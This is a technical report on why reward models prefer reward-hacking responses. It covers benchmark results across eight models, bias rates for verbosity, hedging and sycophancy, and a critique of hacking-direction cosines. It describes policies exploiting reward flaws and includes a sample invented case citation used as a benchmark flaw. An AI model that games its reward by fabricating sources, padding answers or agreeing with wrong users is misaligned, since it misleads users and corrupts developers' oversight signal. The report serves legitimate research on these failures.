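# How reward models represent the features that make them prefer reward-hacking responses

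## How a reward model turns a response into a score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers of language models need such a score because they can't write a formula for most of what they want from a chatbot, such as good legal advice. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research programme based on the assumption that, for many tasks, people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce it. If this holds, it makes sense to collect people's judgments, fit a reward model to them, and then train a second system, called the policy, to score well. In this report, the policy is always a language model.

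In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In policy training, a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Errors in the score end up in the output, and some of them are systematic. For example, a legal answer that is wrong but sounds confident and lawyerly can outscore a plainer, correct one. To explain such errors, researchers look at the internal numbers from which the reward model computes its score. The last step of that computation is simple enough to do by hand.

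### Training on pairs

A reward model is trained on comparisons in which an annotator, human or AI, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking gave several pairs. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to labels like these has a noisy target even if the labels are unbiased.

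The standard way to get from scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on training with human feedback, derives it as follows. Give each response a positive strength p, and let the probability that response a beats response b be p_a / (p_a + p_b). Write each strength as e^r, where r can be any real number, and divide top and bottom by e^(r_a). The probability becomes σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss over all the pairs:

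L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

*OR Else* (2026) notes that the loss is log 2, or about 0.693, when the two scores are equal. The loss falls to about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to about 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower.

The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 2.6 means little without another response's score to compare it with. The InstructGPT team set a zero by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

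### From a vocabulary to a single number

Most reward models start as ordinary transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at each token's position. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight reward model with 8 billion parameters, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. In *reward-lens*, a software library for looking inside reward models, Nadaf (2026) writes the final total as the sum of the token's initial vector, the output of every attention block (which brings in information from earlier positions), and the output of every MLP block (which works on one position at a time).

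An ordinary language model multiplies the last vector by an unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the products determine which token is likely to come next. To build a reward model, developers take that matrix out and put a single row of weights in its place. This row is the reward head, w_r. It acts on the residual stream at the last token of the response, since that is the one position where the transformer has already processed the whole text. The vector there, after the usual final rescaling, is the final hidden state, h. The score is

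r = w_r·h + b

where b is a constant, the bias term. The standard recipe throws away the outputs at every other position, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out.

The head usually starts with random values and is then trained together with the whole transformer, as in *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models to judge cultural propriety. The contents of the hidden state and the weight the head gives them therefore develop together.

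Some reward models are built differently. The one in *OR Else* freezes the transformer and trains a small non-linear network on top of it. ArmoRM, another open-weight model, has 19 separate outputs and mixes them differently depending on the prompt. Neither has a single fixed w_r, so the geometry below fits them loosely at best. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also studies models with no reward head, which compute the reward from the probabilities the language model assigns to the response. The paper found that these models depend more on the particular tokens used than models with a linear head do, and often generalise worse to paraphrases and translations.

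### Directions and a two-dimensional example

The dot product in the formula for r multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. A vector can be pictured as an arrow, and its direction is where the arrow points, regardless of length. By convention, a vector of length 1 represents that direction. The cosine between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The projection of h onto a direction v is (h·v)v, the part of h that lies along v. Subtracting it from h leaves the part at right angles to v.

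For two responses a and b to the same prompt, the gap in score is

r_a − r_b = (w_r·h_a + b) − (w_r·h_b + b) = w_r·(h_a − h_b)

When we subtract one response's score from another's, the bias term cancels, and so does everything the two hidden states have in common. Only the part of the remaining difference that lies along w_r affects the result. A hidden state could contain the information that a citation is fake, but that information would not affect the score if it were orthogonal to w_r.

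Suppose the hidden state has just two entries, the first for correctness and the second for authoritative tone. The reward head has weights w_r = (2, 1) and a bias of 0. In a test pair, the gold response is the better answer, and the hacked response is a matched answer with a deliberate or known flaw.

| Response | Correctness | Authoritative tone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.2 |
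| Hacked | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2 × 0.7 + 1 × 1.2 = 2.6 |

The reward model wrongly scores the hacked response higher than the gold response. Going from gold to hacked changes the hidden state by (−0.3, 1.0), which lowers the score by 0.6 points for correctness and raises it by 1.0 for tone. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the net gap of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% probability that an annotator would pick the hacked response.

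This head gives correctness twice the weight of tone, so its cosine is 0.89 with the correctness axis and 0.45 with the tone axis. It still scores the hacked answer above the gold response, because the hacked answer gives up a little correctness for a lot of tone. With the weight on correctness held at 2, the gold response wins only if the weight on tone is below 0.6. A reward model can therefore be fooled even when its weights favor substance over style, which most people would probably call sensible.

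The 4,096 entries in a Skywork hidden state have no labels such as "tone", and a feature that corresponds to a direction usually spans many entries, so researchers have to estimate these directions. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, average the change from gold to hacked responses to get hacking directions. Others train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned features.

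### Why training puts weight on tone

For one training pair, let d be the chosen response's hidden state minus the rejected one's. With the transformer held fixed, a step of gradient descent adds a multiple of d to w_r, and the multiple is larger the more the current scores disagree with the annotator. If the chosen response in the toy model is at (1.0, 0.8) and the rejected one is at (0.4, 0.3), then d is (0.6, 0.5). A head that starts at zero gains almost as much weight on tone as on correctness, even if the annotator cared only about correctness, because the chosen response is better on both. Only pairs in which tone and correctness don't improve together can correct the weighting, and these may be scarce in ordinary preference data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that if many of the better responses are detailed or polite, a Bradley-Terry model may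 raise the weight on detail and politeness everywhere, including for prompts where neither matters.

Training also changes the scores of responses outside the training set. Razin and colleagues analysed how scores change during training and found that, in models with a linear head, responses influence each other mainly through their hidden states. Raising the score of one confident answer tends to raise the scores of other answers with similar hidden states, even if their wording differs. This is normally a strength of the design, but when the shared feature is spurious, the scoring error carries over to other responses that have it.

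Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such correlations in 2,500 examples from the Skywork data used to train several reward models. When only one response used list-style structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then built test pairs by rewriting responses to exaggerate one feature at a time. Averaged over five features (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

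A correlation in the training data shows where a reward model's flaw could come from, but it is a poor guide to how large the flaw will be. Structure had a bigger skew in the training data than jargon, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on structure in only about 15% of test pairs. They disagreed in more than half of the pairs on jargon, where the training-data annotators had been almost evenly split. Part of the explanation must be that people do like lists, in which case the weight on structure is partly justified. These disagreement rates are also based on human judgments of only 100 pairs per feature.

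*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on the order in which reward models learn these features. It trained models on up to 15 million pairs of responses from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using readers' votes as preferences. Very early in training, the reward model picked the right response in 82% of the pairs where the better answer was longer, but in only 57% of those where it was shorter. As the data grew, the first figure stayed roughly level and the second rose slowly. The model learns to use length first because it is a simple cue that works on most pairs, and it learns the exceptions later. More data evidently reduces this reliance on length, but the models' choices remained more strongly correlated with length than the human labels were.

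### A flaw and its exploitation

The toy reward model has its flaw whether or not a policy is ever trained against it, whereas reward hacking, in the strict sense, is something a policy does. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as optimisation that shifts a policy's probability towards outputs that score high on the stand-in measure but do worse on the true objective. This requires no intention. With a head of (2, 1), one extra unit of tone raises the score as much as half a unit of correctness. If a few confident phrases can supply the tone and correctness would take legal research, training will tend to produce the phrases.

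Papers in this area often use "reward hacking" for both a flaw in the reward model and a policy's exploitation of that flaw. Liu and colleagues do so, although their test measures the flaw in the reward model. In the professional half of their benchmark, GPT-5-mini wrote the flawed answers by rewriting good ones as instructed, so they did not come from a policy optimizing for a high score. Liu and colleagues say they did not study what happens when a policy trains against the reward models they repaired. The flaws a test finds may differ from the ones a policy exploits, since a policy may never produce the answers that a given flaw would reward, and it may also find a flaw that no test pair covers.

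## Fooled preferences, and how they vary with model size and family

Take a test pair with prompt x, gold response y_g and hacked response y_h. It is a fooled pair for a particular reward model if

r(x, y_h) > r(x, y_g)

The gold-preference rate is the share of pairs in which the gold response gets the strictly higher score, so ties count as failures.

The rate ignores the size of the gap. A reward model that scores the hacked answer 0.4 points higher, as in the toy example, does as badly on this measure as one that scores it 10 points higher. This loses information, but raw gaps are hard to compare because each reward model has its own scale. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran several reward models on the same public benchmark in *One Bias After Another*. Good responses beat bad ones by an average of 10.7 points in one 8B model and 2.8 points in another.

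Choosing at random would give a rate of 50%. If a reward model's rate is close to that, it may be unable to tell the two answers apart. If the rate is well below 50%, something in the hacked answers is raising their scores.

### How RewardHackBench builds its pairs

Liu and colleagues introduced RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs in 13 subcategories, alongside HARVE. Law, policy and compliance account for 784 of the pairs. For these, two attorneys admitted to the New York bar drafted or revised the questions and gold answers, working from LLM-written examples and existing legal benchmarks. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each gold answer to introduce one flaw while keeping the length and structure. Three US law students, supervised by attorneys, accepted, revised or rejected the results.

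The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an older test of whether an evaluator can tell an answer that follows the instructions from one that only reads well. Liu and colleagues used 30% of the legal pairs to develop their repair method. The results below come from the remaining 548 legal pairs and all 419 LLMBar pairs, 967 in total.

| Subcategory | Flaw in the hacked answer | Test pairs | Gold-preference rate, worst to best of eight models |
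|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up sources | Cites invented cases | 62 | 34–98% |
| Legalese padding | Same holding in heavier legal language | 69 | 61–87% |
| Citation inflation | Adds citations that don't support the point | 67 | 46–96% |
| Missing elements | Leaves out one part of a legal test | 70 | 46–79% |
| Burden inversion | Swaps which side has the burden of proof | 70 | 87–100% |
| User-aligned reasoning | Bends the reasoning towards what the user wants | 70 | 51–99% |
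| Safety disclaimers | Replaces the answer with disclaimers | 70 | 64–99% |
| Hedge stripping | Removes words like "likely" and "generally" | 70 | 21–77% |
| Neighbor drift (LLMBar) | Answers a similar but different prompt | 134 | 45–90% |
| Instruction drift (LLMBar) | Follows an altered instruction | 92 | 43–96% |
| Confident errors (LLMBar) | Fluent but factually wrong | 47 | 62–81% |
| Subtle errors (LLMBar) | Naturally occurring flaws | 100 | 88–95% |
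| Crafted distractors (LLMBar) | Hand-designed to mislead | 46 | 43–87% |

In the legal pairs, the hacked answer has on average 1.01 times as many words as the gold answer. This mostly rules out length as an explanation, but reward models process tokens, not words, and citations use many tokens because they are full of numbers and abbreviations. In the training pairs for made-up sources, the hacked answers were about 36 to 44 tokens longer, depending on the model's tokenizer, so some length difference remains in the two citation subcategories.

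Six of the eight models scored 100% on burden inversion, while none got above 79% on missing elements. I suspect contradiction is easier to detect than omission, but this is hard to separate from the effect of how the rewrites were made.

A rewrite that swaps the burden of proof but keeps the original outcome is self-contradictory, while one that omits an element contains no false sentence.

### The tenant and the invented case

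One of the pairs on made-up sources concerns a tenant with unreliable heating, recurring mold and documented housing-code violations. The tenant put a month's rent in escrow, and the landlord responded with a termination notice and an eviction suit. The query is about the tenant's defenses and remedies, the procedural steps to take, and the factors courts will consider.

The gold answer cites nothing. It lists possible defenses, such as the implied warranty of habitability and retaliatory eviction, then tells the tenant to keep evidence, file a timely response with the court, attend the hearings and look for legal aid. The hacked answer lists nearly the same defenses in the same order, but supports the first one with "*Garcia v. Evergreen Props.*, 247 A.3d 711 (Pa. Super. Ct. 2020)". The case is invented, but the citation has a volume, page, court and year in the usual format. The answer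 also cites the California Civil Code, although the query names no state and the invented case is from a Pennsylvania court.

A scalar reward model can't look up the case, so it scores each answer using only what its weights encode about real cases and about the kinds of answers that annotators chose. If it scores the *Garcia* answer higher, the pair counts as fooled.

In this example, however, the hacked answer also drops most of the procedural advice the query asked for, so a reward model could score the gold answer higher without detecting anything wrong with the citation. Under Liu and colleagues' review protocol, each pair should have one main flaw, but this pair has at least two. If many pairs are like this, the benchmark overstates how well reward models detect invented sources.

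### Results for eight reward models

The table gives gold-preference rates for the eight open-weight models that Liu and colleagues tested. The legal and LLMBar columns are derived from their subcategory results.

| Reward model | Size | Legal pairs | LLMBar pairs | All pairs | Weakest legal subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 71.0% | 63.0% | 67.5% | Made-up sources, 33.9% |
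| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 70.0% | Missing elements, 45.7% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 66.1% | 85.0% | 74.1% | Hedge stripping, 21.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 82.5% | 83.3% | 82.8% | Citation inflation, 65.7% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 80.7% | 58.5% | 71.0% | Hedge stripping, 57.1% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 8B | 77.9% | 63.7% | 71.8% | Hedge stripping, 40.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 (older) | 8B | 80.5% | 88.8% | 84.1% | Legalese padding, 60.9% |
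| InternLM2 | 20B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 79.9% | Missing elements, 61.4% |

The models' ranking by overall average depends on the benchmark's mix of pairs. GRM has the lowest rate on the legal pairs but the second-highest on LLMBar, and RM-Mistral has nearly the opposite profile.

RM-Bench tests whether reward models can judge substance when style varies. Liu and colleagues ran the same eight models on its hard setting, where the wrong answer has the more polished style, and the ranking was different. The older Skywork 8B model, which came first on RewardHackBench, came fifth with 54.7%, while the 0.6B model, which came last on RewardHackBench, came fourth with 56.9%. So robustness doesn't seem to be a single quantity that some reward models have more of than others.

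### How much of this is noise

GRM's 21.4% on hedge stripping is 15 pairs out of 70. If the true rate is p, the standard error of a rate measured on n independent pairs is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For 15 out of 70, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 12% to 31%. This is far below 50%, so GRM does tend to give higher scores to answers without the hedges.

Most of the other bad results are less clear. With 70 pairs, choosing at random would usually give a rate between 38% and 62%. The smaller InternLM2 model's 45.7% on missing elements and FsfairX's 40.0% on hedge stripping are both within that range. Of the 104 combinations of model and subcategory, ten have rates below 50%, but only two are low enough to rule out chance by the usual 95% standard: GRM on hedge stripping and the 0.6B Skywork model on made-up sources, where the gold answer won 21 of 62 pairs.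 The other eight could come from reward models that fail to detect the flaw, rather than ones that prefer it.

The averages over all 967 pairs are more precise, with a margin of about 2.5 to 3 points either way.

These calculations treat the pairs as independent draws from some larger population, which is an optimistic assumption. All eight models did worse on the 20 hedge-stripping pairs in the training split than on the 70 in the test split. Across all models, the hacked answer won 63% of the time in the training split and 40% in the test split. The 20 training pairs were probably just harder. Since every model gets the same pairs, an unlucky draw shifts all the rates together, so I trust comparisons between models more than the rates themselves.

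### Size, base model and training data

InternLM2 is the only family in the table with two sizes of nominally the same model. The average rises from 70.0% at 1.8B parameters to 79.9% at 20B, well beyond the margin of error. The rate increases in ten subcategories, with the largest gain on user-aligned reasoning, from 51.4% to 91.4%. However, it falls on citation inflation from 95.5% to 79.1% (from 64 to 53 of 67 pairs). A drop that large would be unlikely to occur by chance in a single comparison, but it is only suggestive here because it is the largest drop among 13 comparisons.

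The 3B Skywork model averages 82.8%, compared with 79.9% for the 20B InternLM2 model. In Liu and colleagues' results, the 20B model beats the 3B model on six subcategories, loses on five and ties on two. These results don't support their claim that the 20B model does worse than several smaller models, including the 3B model, on most subcategories. The two are nearly equal on the legal pairs, with 453 and 452 correct out of 548. The 3B model's whole lead comes from LLMBar, where it gets 349 pairs right and the 20B model gets 320.

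"Family" includes at least the base language model and the recipe (the preference data and training method) that turned it into a reward model. The two 3B models in the table both start from Llama 3.2, so the 8.7-point gap between them, all of it on the legal pairs, must come mainly from the recipe. The two 8B models start from closely related versions of Llama 3 and differ by 12.3 points, more than InternLM2 gained from an elevenfold increase in size.

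The cleanest evidence on size comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, who trained a series of reward models on the same 26 million curated preference pairs. Their accuracy on RM-Bench's hard setting was:

| Base model | Smallest | Middle sizes | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 54.8% (0.6B) | 59.7% (1.7B), 67.9% (4B) | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 57.8% (1B) | 67.8% (3B) | 86.5% |

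With the recipe held fixed, models do better with each increase in size. Most of the gain is on the hard pairs, since the Qwen models' accuracy on the easy setting rises only from 90.3% to 91.9%. The effect of the base model varies with size. Llama and Qwen are about level at 3B and 4B but 16 points apart at 8B.

The training recipe matters more than model size or family. The older Skywork model scored 49.3% on this test and its successor scored 86.5%, though both use the same Llama 3.1 8B base. (Liu and colleagues report 54.7% for the older model, apparently because they weight the test's domains differently.) Nemotron-340B, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, scored only 56.1%.

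In the StackExchange experiments, Wang and colleagues also used the same recipe on base models ranging from 1.5B to 72B parameters. The loss fell steadily with more data and larger models on three adversarial test sets, including LLMBar, but showed no such trend on tests of subjective preference. They suggest that reward models' weaknesses may come from too little training data.

Results from Liu, Zeng and colleagues seem to contradict this. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to their training set did not improve on the model they started with, and only curated data helped. The two findings can both be true if the source of the data matters. Wang and colleagues chose StackExchange after finding that models trained on the same number of pairs from Reddit or Quora did clearly worse on most tests.

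### Bias rates in five other models

Averages like these don't show which flaws shrink as models grow. Fein and colleagues measured specific biases in five reward models before applying any correction. Three share the Skywork-V2 recipe and are built on Qwen 0.6B, Qwen 8B and Llama 8B. The fourth is an 8B Llama model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is an older model from 2023 built on DeBERTa.

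The verbosity test used grade-school math problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 477 words). The hedging test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of the correct answer. The sycophancy test used questions that the reward model got right and added a user's suggestion to the prompt.

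| Reward model | Accuracy change when the right answer is verbose | Accuracy change when the right answer is hedged | Agreement with a wrong user | Agreement with a right user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 points | −9.4 points | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | −30.6 | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | −13.9 | −23.1 | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | −7.5 | −27.1 | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | −25.0 | −22.6 | 58% | 100% |

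DeBERTa picks the correct answer 49.5% of the time, about chance, when the answers are similar in length, and 83.7% of the time when the correct answer is padded. The improvement comes only from its preference for long answers. The four newer models prefer short answers. Fein and colleagues think the models' developers overcorrected when they tried to remove the preference for length.

Newer models penalise verbosity only when it is padding. On the varied responses in a general benchmark, all five models still tend to give longer responses higher scores, with rank correlations from 0.27 for Skywork-Llama to 0.61 for DeBERTa. Part of this preference is legitimate because, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out, longer responses often contain more information. A correlation with length therefore can't show that a reward model is fooled, which takes a test that holds correctness fixed,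 as the math problems do.

Hedging a correct answer lowers reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. The 0.6B model scores a hedged correct answer above a blunt wrong one only 28% of the time, averaged over four datasets. DeBERTa's accuracy drops only slightly, but this doesn't show that it is robust to hedging, because its accuracy is near chance even without hedging.

The 0.6B Skywork model also appears in RewardHackBench, and the two results look inconsistent. In Fein and colleagues' test, when the model can identify the right answer, it scores the unhedged version higher at least 97% of the time. On RewardHackBench's hedge-stripping pairs, it scores the *hedged* legal answer higher in 50 of 70. The likely explanation is that the tests use different kinds of hedge. "Courts will generally" describes the law, while "I'm not entirely sure" describes the speaker, and annotators may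 well dislike only the second. If so, a single "hedging bias" is too coarse a description.

Training data can also shift this bias. In one control experiment, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a reward model on pairs whose chosen answers hedged more than the rejected ones. The correlation between its score gaps and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

For sycophancy, the two agreement columns together show how well a model separates users who are right from users who are wrong. AllenAI's model almost always favors agreeing with a user who is right, but it also favors agreeing with a wrong user 58% of the time, on questions where it prefers the correct answer if the user states no opinion. Skywork-Qwen 8B distinguishes the two cases much better.

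Comparing the two Skywork-Qwen models isolates the effect of size. Going from 0.6B to 8B parameters nearly halves agreement with wrong users and cuts the hedging penalty by a quarter, but doesn't reduce the penalty for verbosity. Plausibly, this is because a larger model knows more, which helps it resist a user's wrong answer, but knowing more math wouldn't make it penalize padding less. Position bias shrinks on math questions, where the spread in accuracy across the four answer positions falls from 17.2 to 7.8 points, but on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the spread is small at both sizes.

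A reward model's preferences also depend on the base model it was built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama favoured words about agency, such as "freedom", and models built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". To check that the base model was responsible, they trained reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and even that was not enough with a Qwen base.

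Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, so these are not fooled pairs. But the experiment shows that two reward models trained on the same comparisons can still score answers differently because they started from different base models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related effect in which reward models slightly prefer text written by their own base model.

### Hard cases for the definition

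Calling a pair "fooled" assumes that the gold answer is better. This is less certain for legalese padding, where the hacked answer reaches the same holding in denser legal language. The plainer version is better for a tenant, but a judge may find the two equally good, and a reward model that scored the padded one higher would have made no legal mistake. Such a pair shows a preference about style, and whether that preference counts as an error depends on who the answer is for.

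Leaving out the 69 legalese pairs doesn't change the order of the eight models. It matters more for individual models, because legalese padding is the weakest legal subcategory for the older Skywork 8B model, which has the best average.

Hedge stripping has a milder version of the same problem. Removing "likely" from a prediction makes the answer worse when the legal question is unsettled, but when the law is settled, the hedge was unnecessary and the blunt answer is arguably better. The label therefore assumes that the attorneys hedged only where they should have.

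GPT-4o-mini produced the flawed answers in PreferenceHack, an earlier benchmark from *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), by making wrong answers longer, putting them into lists or giving them a more positive tone. Like the legal rewrites, these answers did not come from a policy in training. A reward model may pick one because of the added style or because it missed the original error. Scoring the wrong answer with and without the added style would separate these two explanations.

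Scores on LLMBar varied with how the pairs were constructed. All eight models scored between 88% and 95% on naturally occurring flaws, but between 43% and 87% on distractors that people designed to mislead evaluators. A low score on those distractors is therefore weak evidence of how often a reward model errs on ordinary outputs.

Rare errors can matter a lot when a developer selects for high scores. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers contain an invented citation, and the reward model scores those answers above all others. With best-of-64 selection, the chance that at least one of the 64 answers contains an invented citation is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%, and whenever one does, the developer keeps such an answer. Response pairs written to order can't establish whether a real policy produces such answers even 1% of the time.

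## The hacking direction and its angle to the reward head

When a reward model scores a hacked answer above the gold one, their hidden states must differ in a way that raises the reward head's output. A single pair isn't enough to identify that difference, because two answers about a tenant's heating, for example, also differ in word order, in the advice they leave out and in other ways unrelated to the flaw. Averaging the hidden-state differences over several pairs with the same flaw should cancel much of this unrelated variation and leave the change the pairs share. The hacking direction is this average, scaled to length 1.

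### From fooled pairs to a direction

Liu and colleagues estimate a separate direction for each reward model and subcategory:

1. Score the subcategory's training pairs and keep only the fooled ones.
2. For each fooled pair, subtract the gold response's final hidden state from the hacked response's: d_i = h_hacked − h_gold.
3. Average these differences over the N fooled pairs to get m.
4. Divide m by its length to get the hacking direction, v = m / ‖m‖.

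The toy reward model from earlier has one fooled pair, with d = (−0.3, 1.0). The length of d is 1.04, so v is about (−0.29, 0.96), which points mostly toward a more authoritative tone and slightly toward less correctness. The head, w_r = (2, 1), has length 2.24. Its cosine with v is 0.4 / (1.04 × 2.24), or about 0.17, so the angle between them is 80 degrees.

For each model, Liu and colleagues estimated directions only in the three or four legal subcategories where it had the lowest gold-preference rates on the training pairs. This gives 31 combinations of model and subcategory. Each has 18 to 20 training pairs, and the model is fooled on about nine of them on average.

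Fein and colleagues use nearly the same method but skip the first step of filtering pairs by which version the reward model prefers. To get their hedging direction, they average the hidden states of all the hedged answers and subtract the average for the same answers without the hedge. Because the answers are matched, this equals the average of the pairwise differences, so the missing filter is the only important difference between the two methods.

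### What the cosine measures

Since w_r·d_i is the score gap between the hacked and gold responses, averaging over pairs gives

cos(w_r, v) = (average score gap) / (‖w_r‖ × ‖m‖)

The cosine therefore has the same sign as the average score gap. The cosine's size also depends on how much the hidden state changes in total, including changes that don't affect the score. Suppose the toy hidden state had a third entry for jargon, which the head gives zero weight, and the hacked answer raised that entry by 2. The score gap would still be 0.4, but the cosine would fall from 0.17 to 0.08.

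Squaring the cosine gives the share of v's squared length that lies along w_r. For a cosine of 0.24, this is about 6%, and the other 94% has no effect on the score.

### The measured cosines

Liu and colleagues computed each cosine twice, once from all the training pairs in a subcategory and once from only the fooled pairs. The table gives each model's averages, and its last two columns give the fooled-only cosines for missing elements and hedge stripping, which were among the weakest subcategories for all eight models.

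| Reward model | Size | All pairs | Fooled pairs | Missing elements | Hedge stripping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | +0.06 | +0.17 | +0.18 | +0.16 |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | +0.12 | +0.52 | +0.60 | +0.50 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | +0.03 | +0.23 | +0.27 | +0.33 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | −0.21 | +0.20 | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 8B | 0.00 | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.14 |
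| Skywork-Llama-3.1 (older) | 8B | −0.09 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.23 |
| InternLM2 | 20B | −0.28 | +0.25 | +0.22 | +0.20 |
| Mean | | −0.05 | +0.24 | | |

The fooled-only cosine shows no trend with model size across the eight models (the rank correlation is zero). It is lower in the larger InternLM2 model than in the smaller one (0.25 versus 0.52), and this difference isn't only due to the two models having different weak subcategories, because it also appears in both of the subcategories they share. But the two 8B models also differ widely (0.11 and 0.29) despite being the same size, and the 1.8B model is an outlier that would dominate any line fitted to eight points.

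Comparing cosines between models is also risky because a cosine can change even when the model's outputs don't. Cain (2026) points out in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that you can stretch a hidden state along some axis and shrink the next layer's weights to match without changing any output. In the toy model, halving the units of tone doubles every tone value. If the head's weight on tone is also halved, every score stays the same, but the cosine falls from 0.17 to 0.10. Doubling the units instead, with the weight adjusted to match, would raise it to 0.24. When Cain applied such transformations to a small network trained on handwritten digits, its predictions did not change, but the cosines between its hidden states changed by 0.13 on average.

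Llama-style reward models have this freedom. Their final rescaling multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight, so doubling one of those weights and halving the matching entry of w_r leaves every score unchanged. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) raised the problem for simpler models, where dot products are well defined but cosines can be arbitrary. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the arbitrariness disappears if the vectors are constrained to length 1. This suggests that a partial remedy for reward models is to take the hidden state after its overall size has been fixed but before the learned weights are applied, and to fold those weights into the head. Until someone does this, the difference between 0.52 and 0.25 could partly reflect the scale each model learned for each entry of its hidden state. The sign of a cosine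 doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on scores.

### Selection fixes the sign

Using only fooled pairs raises the mean cosine from −0.05 to +0.24. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that fooled examples better isolate the direction the reward model rewards. However, the filter would produce a positive cosine whatever the hacked answers contained.

By definition, each fooled pair satisfies

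w_r·(h_hacked − h_gold) > 0

Every fooled-only cosine must be positive if h is the vector the head takes as input, because the average of positive numbers is positive and dividing by the two vectors' lengths can't change its sign. All 31 are positive, ranging from 0.05 to 0.68.

An example with the same toy head and four pairs of answers shows how little the filter needs to work with. In each pair, a coin toss decides which answer to call "hacked".

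| Pair | Change in correctness | Change in tone | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| 2 | +0.3 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| 3 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| 4 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

The four changes cancel exactly, so the pairs have no shared difference. The filter keeps pairs 1 and 3, whose average change is (0.35, 0.25), which has a cosine of 0.99 with w_r. Although the data contains no hacks, the procedure produces a "hacking direction" that points mostly towards correctness and is almost parallel to the reward head.

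The cosines computed from all pairs avoid this filter, but they mostly reflect how often the reward model was fooled. Of the 31 combinations, the cosine is positive in all 12 where the model was fooled on more than half of the training pairs, and negative in all 16 where it was fooled on fewer than half. In the other three, it was fooled on exactly half, and the cosines are +0.32, +0.003 and −0.05.

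Filtering also tended to raise the cosine more when it removed more pairs. The average increase was 0.46 in the six combinations where at most a quarter of the pairs were fooled, compared with 0.03 in the four where at least three quarters were. The largest change was for the 1.8B InternLM2 model on safety disclaimers, where the cosine went from −0.54 with all 20 pairs to +0.28 with only the eight fooled ones. The negative value means that, averaged over all the pairs, replacing an answer with disclaimers moved this model's hidden state against the reward head.

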